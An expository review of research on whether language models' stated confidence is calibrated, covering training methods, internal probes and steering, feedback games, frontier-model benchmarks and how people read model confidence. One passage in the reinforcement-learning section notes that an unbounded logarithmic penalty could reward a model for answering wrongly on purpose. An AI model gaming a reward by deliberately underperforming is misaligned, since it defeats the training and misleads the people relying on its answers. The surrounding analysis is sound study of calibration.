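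The first failure has a less interesting possible explanation. A model that has only practised choosing between questions may keep stating about 90% confidence for everything, which would hide any improvement in its ability to rank. This explanation doesn't apply to the second failure, since choosing a question requires no numbers. But the second failure is less clear than the summary suggests. After learning to rate answers, GPT-4.1-mini more often picked the question it got right on MetaMedQA (0.66 → 0.74) and LegalBench (0.70 → 0.74), and less often on TruthfulQA (0.47 → 0.44). The simple average of those changes is +0.03.

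Training on both tasks together raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUC on the new domains by a further 0.03 and lowered its ECE by 0.04, compared with training on ratings alone. However, its ECE on TruthfulQA remained higher than before any training. The agreement score for the model's comparisons also rose from 0.67 to 0.73.

Llama's ratings gained about as much on average, but its comparisons were slightly worse than with comparison training alone (0.66 versus 0.69). On TruthfulQA, its AUC fell below the untrained model's. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that joint training pushes a model towards a partly shared representation of uncertainty, but this evidently doesn't happen in every model. Joint training presumably also used about twice as many examples, which may explain some of the benefit. Training another model on twice as many ratings would separate the two explanations.

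### Training on correctness directly

Agreement takes a lot of compute to measure and is only a proxy for correctness. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on whether its answer was correct, using one answer per question.

When a language model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to every number it could write. Let $q_i$ be the probability of writing $i$ percent, and let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. ConfTuner's penalty, which Li and colleagues call the tokenized Brier score, is the average Brier penalty over the numbers the model might have written:

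$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-p) + \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(\frac{i}{100} - p\right)^2$$

This is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to $p$. For an answer with a 66.7% chance of being right, that number is 67. The training data doesn't need to include 67 as a target. Right answers push the model's confidence up, wrong answers push it down, and over many similar questions the two balance near the true rate.

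Li and colleagues trained three small open models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. They then tested them on four unseen datasets: GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps. The table averages the four. (The averages in the paper also include HotpotQA.)

| | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unseen datasets | AUC, HotpotQA | AUC, unseen datasets |
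|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Contrary to the usual pattern, the models kept less than a third of their ECE improvement on the unseen datasets, while two of the three gained more AUC there than on HotpotQA. One reason is that the models were most overconfident on HotpotQA, so there was less to correct on the other datasets. The results behind these averages were uneven. Qwen's ECE on GSM8K stayed at 0.13, and Ministral's AUC on StrategyQA stayed at 0.51, which is practically chance.

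On TruthfulQA, where Steyvers and colleagues found worse calibration, all three of these models improved. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE, for example, fell from 0.38 to 0.20. These models started with a much larger error, so lowering their confidence could help more, and their improvement doesn't necessarily mean that ConfTuner is the better method.

The training also carried over to confidence expressed in words. When Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model to rate its confidence as "high", "medium" or "low" instead of as a percentage, its average AUC over the five datasets was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model using the same words. The trained model's average with percentages was 0.67.

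They also had the Llama model rate answers from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. Its ratings were better than GPT-4o's own, with an average ECE of 0.10 against 0.16 and an AUC of 0.63 against 0.59. The Llama model can't have been using knowledge of its own ability here, so it must have learned something about which questions are hard or which answers look wrong. That may also explain part of its success at rating its own answers.

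### Rewarding calibration during reinforcement learning

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. Usually the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident guess then costs nothing, and Damani and colleagues argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that this often makes calibration worse. They subtract a Brier penalty for the stated confidence $c$:

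$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the model states confidence $c$ and its chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (c-p)^2$. This is highest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so raising accuracy also raises the expected reward.

Some proper scoring rules would lack this second property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. A model that had a 50% chance of being right and stated 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

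Damani and colleagues report that their reward improves calibration both on the kinds of problem used in training and on others. Wang and colleagues reran the method on Qwen3-8B, training it on mathematics and testing it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight in other areas, such as general knowledge and reading comprehension. They also tried their own preparatory training stage, CalibSFT.

| Training | AUC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUC, other areas | ECE, other areas |
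|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Calibration reward | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The rerun supports the claim that calibration improves outside mathematics, but an ECE of 0.31 is still very high. About 79% of the ECE improvement carried over, compared with 35% of the AUC improvement. As with the source datasets of Steyvers and colleagues, this was an easy test for calibration because the model was badly overconfident in the other areas too.

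Wang and colleagues trace the remaining problem to the confidence levels that models give before training starts. In three small open models, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers usually came with high confidence. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that a model produces, so if the model almost never gives a confidence of 30%, training rarely reinforces that number, even when it would have received a higher reward.

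Training pushes a model only weakly towards a confidence value it rarely states, even when that value is correct. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards an option equals the probability of choosing it times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time and can state a confidence of either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% half the time, the push towards that value is 0.106. If it states 30% only 1% of the time, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker, although 30% is the correct confidence in both cases. During training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUC did not rise, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model shifting among a few favourite values.

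CalibSFT gives the model practice with the full range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each training question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the success rate on that question and the result of that answer (1 or 0). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They then picked equal numbers of examples for each confidence value and had the model learn the reasoning only from right answers.

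By itself, this preparation worsened discrimination outside mathematics, lowering AUC from 0.66 to 0.61, even though it cut ECE by nearly half. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have called the transfer successful. When followed by reinforcement learning, the preparation improved both average AUC and average ECE, in mathematics and elsewhere, with all five calibration rewards that Wang and colleagues tried.

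CalibSFT alone also made Qwen3-8B clearly underconfident on GSM8K, a problem suspected on TruthfulQA as well. The model got about 94% of the questions right both before and after this stage, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. A model that is right 94.6% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5.4 points on average, so nearly all of that error must have been underconfidence. The even spread of confidence targets may have contributed, since it included far more low numbers than are appropriate for an easy test, although Wang and colleagues report that balancing the targets made little difference to calibration overall. Reinforcement learning then brought the ECE back to 0.03.

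Wang and colleagues also checked whether a model's average confidence is higher on benchmarks where it does better, which is impossible for a model that always states the same confidence. Across the eight benchmarks outside mathematics, the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy was 0.51 with the calibration reward alone and 0.73 with CalibSFT first. With only eight benchmarks, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 0.51 is therefore very weak evidence that the model adjusts its confidence to unfamiliar tasks, and the 0.73 is modest evidence.

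### Current frontier models

All the models trained in these studies are much weaker than the best current models. GPT-4.1-mini dates from April 2025, and most of the others have about 8 billion parameters. Recent studies of stronger models have tested finished systems instead of training them, so they show how good stated confidence is now, but not whether training on one subject improves it on another.

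*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares recent models on a common set of questions:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

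The last column, calculated from each model's accuracy, gives the Brier score the model would get if it stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Opus improves on this baseline by about twice as much, so its stated confidence adds more information. Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating 55% every time. It belongs to a newer generation than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so calibration doesn't necessarily improve with each release. These figures pool all the questions, which can hide large differences between subjects, as it did in the TruthfulQA result.

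Some frontier models still behave much like a model that always states the same confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had a mean confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. Across models from six laboratories, 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%, and only 15 had one below 50%.

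*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more favourable result for newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models. When these models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources, their verdicts were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of older models. But a judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, so consistency is no substitute for calibration.

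In the most demanding test, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol had to say which of 100 mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis it could resolve. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that the model substantially overestimated its ability but still ranked the conjectures usefully. Mathematicians could use its confidence to decide which conjectures to give it first, but not to predict which ones it would resolve.

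## What a model's stated confidence draws on

A model that states 80% confidence could have arrived at that number in several ways. It might use information about its own chance of being right, such as how strongly it favours one answer over the others. It might use general signs of difficulty that apply to any model, such as how obscure the subject is. Or it might follow a habit learned in training, such as writing 95% after any fluent answer.

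Each of these can produce good calibration on one task, but they lead to different results when the task or the model changes:

| Stated confidence draws on | On a harder task | When a stronger model answers the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own chance of being right | Falls about as far as accuracy | Rises on the questions it can newly answer |
| General signs of difficulty | Falls if the questions look harder | Stays the same |
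| Habits of expression | Hardly changes | Changes only if the new model has different habits |

Suppose a model has seen an unusual amount of text about Finnish inheritance law. Questions on the subject look obscure, so the model will state too little confidence if it judges only by general difficulty. It will state high confidence if it can use information about its own knowledge. Stated confidence probably draws on both, and researchers have tried to separate the two by looking inside models, by asking one model to predict another's success, and by giving models feedback in the prompt.

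### Two signals inside the model

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model will answer correctly. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

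Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated when asked to rate itself without answering. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on test questions. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer. They report the same separation in small Llama and Mistral models, and conclude that these models encode good information about their accuracy but don't use it when stating their confidence.

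The models' poor calibration is more direct evidence that they fail to use the information than the right angle between the directions, which doesn't establish this by itself. Two signals inside a model can rise and fall together even if their directions are at right angles. Similarly, height and weight are at right angles on a chart, yet taller people tend to weigh more.

Miao and Ungar also found that the two signals conflicted when a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. With a different method for finding the directions, they got a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 for the rating alone and −0.63 for the combined prompt, although these figures come from different layers. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is questionable. Their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model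 had written any reasoning. The instruction to do both tasks must have caused the change.

They then used the accuracy signal to correct stated confidence, in three steps:

1. They gave the model the same questions with 11 different instructions, so that it sometimes stated very high confidence and sometimes very low. Subtracting the average low-confidence activations from the average high-confidence ones gave a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations raises stated confidence, and subtracting it lowers stated confidence.
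2. For each new question, the probe predicted the model's success rate before the model began to answer.
3. They looked up how much steering would, on average, produce that level of confidence, and applied it while the model rated itself.

The table gives the effect on calibration for MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The last column shows the result when a steering vector made from MATH was applied to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

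| | ECE on MATH, before → after steering | Mean confidence on MMLU, strongest downward → strongest upward steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 → 0.04 | 4% → 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 → 0.03 | 8% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 → 0.11 | 58% → 69% |

The vector also changes the model's stated confidence outside mathematics, though only weakly in Qwen. It controls only how high that confidence is, while the probe supplies the information about which value would be right. Miao and Ungar report better calibration only on MATH. If the probe fails on legal questions, steering will still change the model's stated confidence, but to the wrong values.

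It is also unclear how much of the accuracy signal is specific to the model. Activations at the end of a mathematics problem must contain a good deal of information about how hard the problem looks, and problems that are hard for one model are hard for most. One could test this by training a probe on a second model's activations to predict the first model's success. If it did as well as a probe trained on the first model's own activations, the signal would mostly reflect general difficulty.

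### What calibration training changes

If a model already has a usable signal, training may only need to teach it to turn that signal into a number. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) find evidence for this in Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained by reinforcement learning with the same calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used.

Before training, the model stated 87% confidence on average and was right 35% of the time. Afterwards it stated 40% and was right 36% of the time. (The paper gives an ECE of 0.383 before training, which can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the confidence gap, and the gap was 0.52.)

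Guo and colleagues found that training changed the model's next-token probabilities mostly at the digit that expresses confidence, and very little in the reasoning before it. The overall arrangement of the model's activations at that digit stayed almost the same in every layer. Before training, the activations ended up favouring high digits for both right and wrong answers, but after training, the late layers shifted them towards low digits for many of the wrong answers.

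This suggests that training mainly changed a late step, which turns an existing signal into a stated number. The signal seems to come from the whole of the reasoning. Replacing the activations at the confidence digit barely changed the output, while replacing them at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect. The researchers treat this last result as only suggestive.

Training did more than lower the model's stated confidence. It also widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, which a uniform drop couldn't have done. Before training, mean confidence was 93% for right answers and 84% for wrong ones. After training, the gap was between 16 and 36 points, depending on the dataset. But the late step worked better on some datasets than others. The table shows results after training, with mean confidence calculated from the published averages for right and wrong answers.

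| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 14% | 23% | 0.09 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (multi-step questions) | 28% | 44% | 0.16 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 36% | 38% | 0.09 |
| Natural Questions (open factual questions) | 48% | 50% | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 68% | 48% | 0.21 |

Accuracy varied by 54 points across the datasets, but mean confidence varied by only 27. On TriviaQA, the easiest set, the trained model was underconfident by about 21 points, though its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones by 22 points. The internal signal was useful there, but the model converted it into the wrong number. The same kind of error is likely on a new task if the same signal goes with a different success rate. These results don't test transfer, because that would require datasets left out of training.

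The researchers also trained a Qwen model in the same way. It reached a very low ECE, but mostly by stating low confidence, which is enough for good calibration on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

If stated confidence draws on private information, a model should predict its own success better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this with two open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained each to predict whether Llama would answer an MMLU question correctly, without showing it Llama's answer. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2%. The two models were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's success.

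Xiao and colleagues infer that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness, but their accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would have been right about 78% of the time. Neither model clearly did better than that. Two predictors that have learned almost nothing will look equally good even if one could have learned more. AUC is a better measure here because always predicting "correct" does not raise it.

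When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers (it gets 83.5% of MMLU right). Someone who knows that the answer is Helsinki can mark "Oslo" wrong without knowing anything about the person who wrote it.

The second experiment is more persuasive. It compared one shared predictor with eight separate predictors, each trained on the answers of one model. The shared predictor was Qwen3-8B, trained on the answers of all eight models, together with the models' names and whether each answer was right. Both approaches used the same total amount of training. The shared predictor was more accurate by 2.2 percentage points on average, and its AUC was higher by 0.041. For Google's Gemma3-27B, AUC rose from 0.811 to 0.865. The benefit of including records from seven other models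 suggests that success doesn't depend mainly on facts peculiar to each model. The predictor seems to have learned which questions are hard for models in general, which answers are wrong, and how wrong answers tend to be phrased.

The shared predictor transferred well to models that weren't in its training data, but less well to new datasets. On a new dataset, it ranked answers better than a predictor trained on that dataset, but it needed recalibration to match that predictor's ECE. The recalibration used 5% of the new dataset, roughly 700 graded answers. The shared predictor's ranking transferred better than its level of confidence, unlike in most of the fine-tuning experiments.

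These results are about the probability a model gives to the word "yes" when judging an answer, and stated percentages may behave differently. The results also don't rule out private information that the training failed to bring out. The comparison of different versions of one model, described in the first section, is consistent with some private information, since confidence was still informative where general difficulty couldn't be.

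Other research supports a different kind of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues, cited in Barkan, Black and Sourbut's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), studied whether models can predict how they would behave in a given situation, and claim in their title that models "can learn about themselves by introspection". But a model that can predict its behaviour may not be able to predict its success. For example, it could know for certain that it would answer "Oslo" without knowing that this was wrong.

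### Practising with a scored game

Feedback in the prompt can change a model's stated confidence without training. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it can learn only from reading its own record. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a record from one benchmark improves calibration on others.

**The game.** The model answers 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, each with four options, and states its confidence. If it states confidence $c$, it scores

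$$30\log_2(4c) \text{ if right}, \qquad 30\log_2\!\left(\frac{4(1-c)}{3}\right) \text{ if wrong.}$$

A model that states 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly, scores zero whether its answer is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The scoring rule is proper, meaning that a model gets its highest expected score by stating its true chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 65% of the time averages 15 points a question if it states 65%, about 5 if it states 90%, and −27 if it states 99%.

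The researchers write out a record of all 50 rounds as text. Each entry has the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the score, with running averages and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident."

They show the model this record before every test question and tell it to adjust if confidence was too high or too low. They also ask it to think step by step before answering.

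The test questions came from MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K, so the game and the tests used different benchmarks. Averaged over four models, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130, a reduction of 58%. Thinking step by step accounts for most of that, as the researchers' own comparison shows:

| | Neither | Game record only | Step-by-step reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, MMLU-Pro | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
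| ECE, TriviaQA | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| ECE, GSM8K | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| ECE, average | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy, average | 64% | 63% | 78% | 77% |
| AUC, average | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The game record alone reduced ECE by 10%. Adding it to step-by-step reasoning reduced ECE by a further 22%, from 0.166 to 0.130. The 22% reduction is a fairer estimate of what feedback contributed, and the improvement appeared in all four models.

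Much of the remaining improvement comes from higher accuracy rather than better self-assessment. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-27B solved 30% of the GSM8K problems, and its ECE of 0.69 implies that it stated about 99% confidence. With reasoning, it solved 95% and still stated about 99%. Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K account for 64% of the total fall in ECE over the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Without these two, the reduction is 35% instead of 58%.

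The record seems to have changed the models' level of confidence more than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding it to step-by-step reasoning lowered AUC for three of the four models. The record could also worsen calibration that was already good. On GSM8K, the record alone raised the ECE of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from 0.01 to 0.05.

Fang and colleagues believe that the record shows a stable tendency of the model, which would explain why it helps on other subjects. A simpler explanation is that the models follow advice to state lower numbers, like the students in Bornstein and Zickafoose's experiment who learned only that most people had been overconfident. This fits two other results from Fang and colleagues. Ten rounds of the game worked about as well as 50, and a quite different scoring rule made almost no difference.

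That second rule added $c - \tfrac14$ to the score for a right answer and subtracted the same amount for a wrong one. It is not strictly proper, contrary to the paper's description. If the model is right with probability $q$, its expected score is $(2q-1)(c-\tfrac14)$, so whenever $q$ is above one half it does best by stating the highest confidence allowed. Even so, average ECE differed by only 0.011 between the two rules, so the models evidently weren't working out which confidence would score best. Giving a model another model's record, or just the sentence "You tend to be overconfident", would show whether its own results matter.

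### Learning from failed contracts

Barkan and colleagues gave models feedback in a setting where overconfidence cost money. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, with tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if its program worked and losing $1 if it didn't. They chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success, with all its earlier contracts and results still in the prompt. They ran this nine-contract sequence 512 times for each model.

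Every model stayed overconfident, with an average estimate above 50% even on the ninth contract, but some still learned a good deal. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat, and by the fifth contract it was accepting contracts only about half the time, which is the right proportion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the same kind of feedback, but its estimates barely changed and its profit stayed near zero.

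The models that earned more mostly became more selective without getting better at telling which tasks they could do. Being selective made their existing ability useful. Suppose a model can sort tasks into two halves, succeeding at 65% of one and 35% of the other. If it accepts everything, it breaks even. If it accepts only the better half, it makes 15 cents per contract offered, although its ranking of the tasks hasn't changed. A change in the level of confidence can therefore be valuable by itself when someone has to decide whether to act.

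The experiment doesn't test transfer, because the feedback and the new tasks came from the same benchmark. The researchers also chose the 50% success rate, so a model that learned to expect failure half the time would be right about these contracts but might be wrong about other programming jobs.

### Confidence before and after doing a task

Attempting a task should also provide information, even without feedback. In the two-quiz experiment, people overestimated their scores less after taking the first quiz than before. Barkan and colleagues looked for a similar effect in ten model configurations working on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The models could take up to 70 actions per problem, such as running a program, and estimated their chance of success after each action.

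Only GPT-4o, the weakest of them, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUC rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting point. They quickly became confident on the problems they went on to solve, but their confidence on the others kept rising slowly, which made the two groups harder to tell apart by confidence. Several Sonnet models recovered when they were made to review their finished answers. AUC was significantly higher after the task than after the first step in only four of the ten configurations.

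Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' confidence before and after they answered trivia questions and interpreted hand-drawn pictures. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models' confidence in that study was about as accurate as people's or better, but many models were more overconfident after answering than before. This may be because a model takes having produced a fluent answer as evidence that the answer is right.

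## How people decide when to trust a model's stated confidence

A fluent answer may also persuade the reader. Suppose a solicitor asks a language model 50 contract-law questions she already knows the answers to. The model sounds sure on 30 of them and gets 27 of those right. She then asks it about tax law, and it sounds just as sure, so she concludes that its answer is about 90% likely to be right.

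She has read the wording as a sign of how confident the model is, and then assumed that this confidence means the same thing on both subjects:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{sounds sure, tax}) = \Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{sounds sure, contracts})$$

She can misjudge how likely the model is to be right if its wording doesn't reflect that likelihood, or if she responds to something else, such as the length of the answer. Even if she reads the model perfectly, she can be wrong to apply the same judgment to tax law, because the same level of confidence can go with a different success rate there.

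### Reading confidence from wording

Language models usually don't give a percentage for their confidence, so readers have to judge from the text how sure the model is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers do this. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025.

The researchers compared people's judgments with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true". The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

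Of these participants, 122 saw the explanations that the models gave by default:

| | Model's accuracy | AUC, model's internal confidence | AUC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

(The paper calls the third model GPT-4o, but the researchers used the smaller version.) The models had useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the reader. People also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the ECE of people's estimates was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

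The choice of questions may explain some of that overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to spread the models' internal confidence fairly evenly, which probably produced more doubtful answers than an ordinary sample would. A participant who expected a model to do as well as usual would have been too optimistic about this set. But that doesn't explain the low AUCs, because expecting too much of every answer leaves the ranking unchanged.

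The other 179 participants saw explanations that stated the model's confidence as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Some of these explanations were long, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others were short (24 to 34 words), and some gave only the answer and this confidence level, in about nine words.

People's estimates followed the wording in the right direction for all three models. But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. The extra text didn't help them find the errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine words. Both figures are low partly because the wording was varied without regard to the model's internal confidence, so "sure" was often misleading. People could still have noticed bad reasoning in the explanations, but they apparently didn't.

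Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses where the two already matched, such as "not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both moved closer to the model's. No participant used a model whose wording was consistently informative, so the result doesn't show how people's trust would develop with practice.

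Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped participants estimate its accuracy but didn't improve their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The wording helped them see which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough about the subjects to find better ones.

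A stated percentage would remove some of the guesswork, because readers wouldn't have to decide what "somewhat sure" means. These experiments didn't include percentages, so they don't show whether a long explanation would still sway readers who also saw a percentage.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound surer than its internal confidence warrants. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that after giving an answer, the model continues with whatever text best fits it, which is usually an argument for that answer. They didn't test either idea, but the second would fit the finding that many models become more overconfident after answering.

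### Extending trust from one question to another

Suppose the solicitor has correctly judged how far to trust the model on contracts. Whether she should trust it on tax depends on how its abilities in the two subjects are related, which she can only guess.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of guess the human generalisation function. It gives a person's belief $b(x \mid x', f)$ that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly, after seeing the model's answer to another question $x'$. People use the model where they believe it will succeed, so its results in practice depend on their beliefs as well as its ability.

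A more capable model can therefore do worse in use. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user works out that the first model is good only for arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets no errors. She sees the second model handle multivariable calculus and assumes it can do any mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

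To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments online. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles, in two benchmarks. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change.

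BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict fairly well from the text whether people would revise their estimate, with an AUC of 0.81. Its predictions suggest that people respond more to failure than to success. For random pairs, the average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

People's generalisations were often wrong. Respondents who saw a correct answer to a question about household spending became more confident that the model could solve an arithmetic problem. Llama-2-70B, an open model, answered the spending question correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. It also solved a puzzle about which footballers had swapped positions, but failed another with almost the same wording.

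Vafa and colleagues also claim that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly. They scored eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4, by comparing the models' answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question scores

$$y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on doubting the wrong answers. The researchers scaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. With equal weights, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca the worst (0.466). With $\alpha = 99$, meant to represent a user who needs to be 99% sure before using the model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

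The reversal may occur because a better model shows people more right answers to generalise from, which raises their expectations even for questions it will get wrong. But the effect is tiny. With $\alpha = 99$, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so the two scores mean that people would have given the questions behind those answers roughly a 62% chance of being answered correctly with GPT-4 and 61% with Alpaca. Such a small difference could easily be noise in a sample of 500 pairs of questions. Also, a user who needs to be 99% sure wouldn't use either model on a question she rated at 62%. The examples of mistaken generalisation are much better evidence than this comparison.

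### Judging difficulty by human standards

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a reason for these mistakes, which is that people assume an AI finds the same things hard as they do. In their model, the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, and people judge a task's difficulty for an AI as

$$\tilde\delta_{\text{AI}} = \lambda\,\delta_{\text{human}} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_{\text{AI}}$$

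where $\lambda$ is the degree of projection. Someone with $\lambda = 1$ believes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right and did about as well on problems that people found hard as on easy ones. One group of 222 participants predicted how a random person had done on a selection of the problems, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done.

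The second group's average prediction was 80%, very close to the truth. But they overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest problems, where they expected about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected about 65%. For every 10-point increase in a problem's difficulty for people, the group's predictions for ChatGPT fell by 3.2 points. Predictions for a human fell about twice as much.

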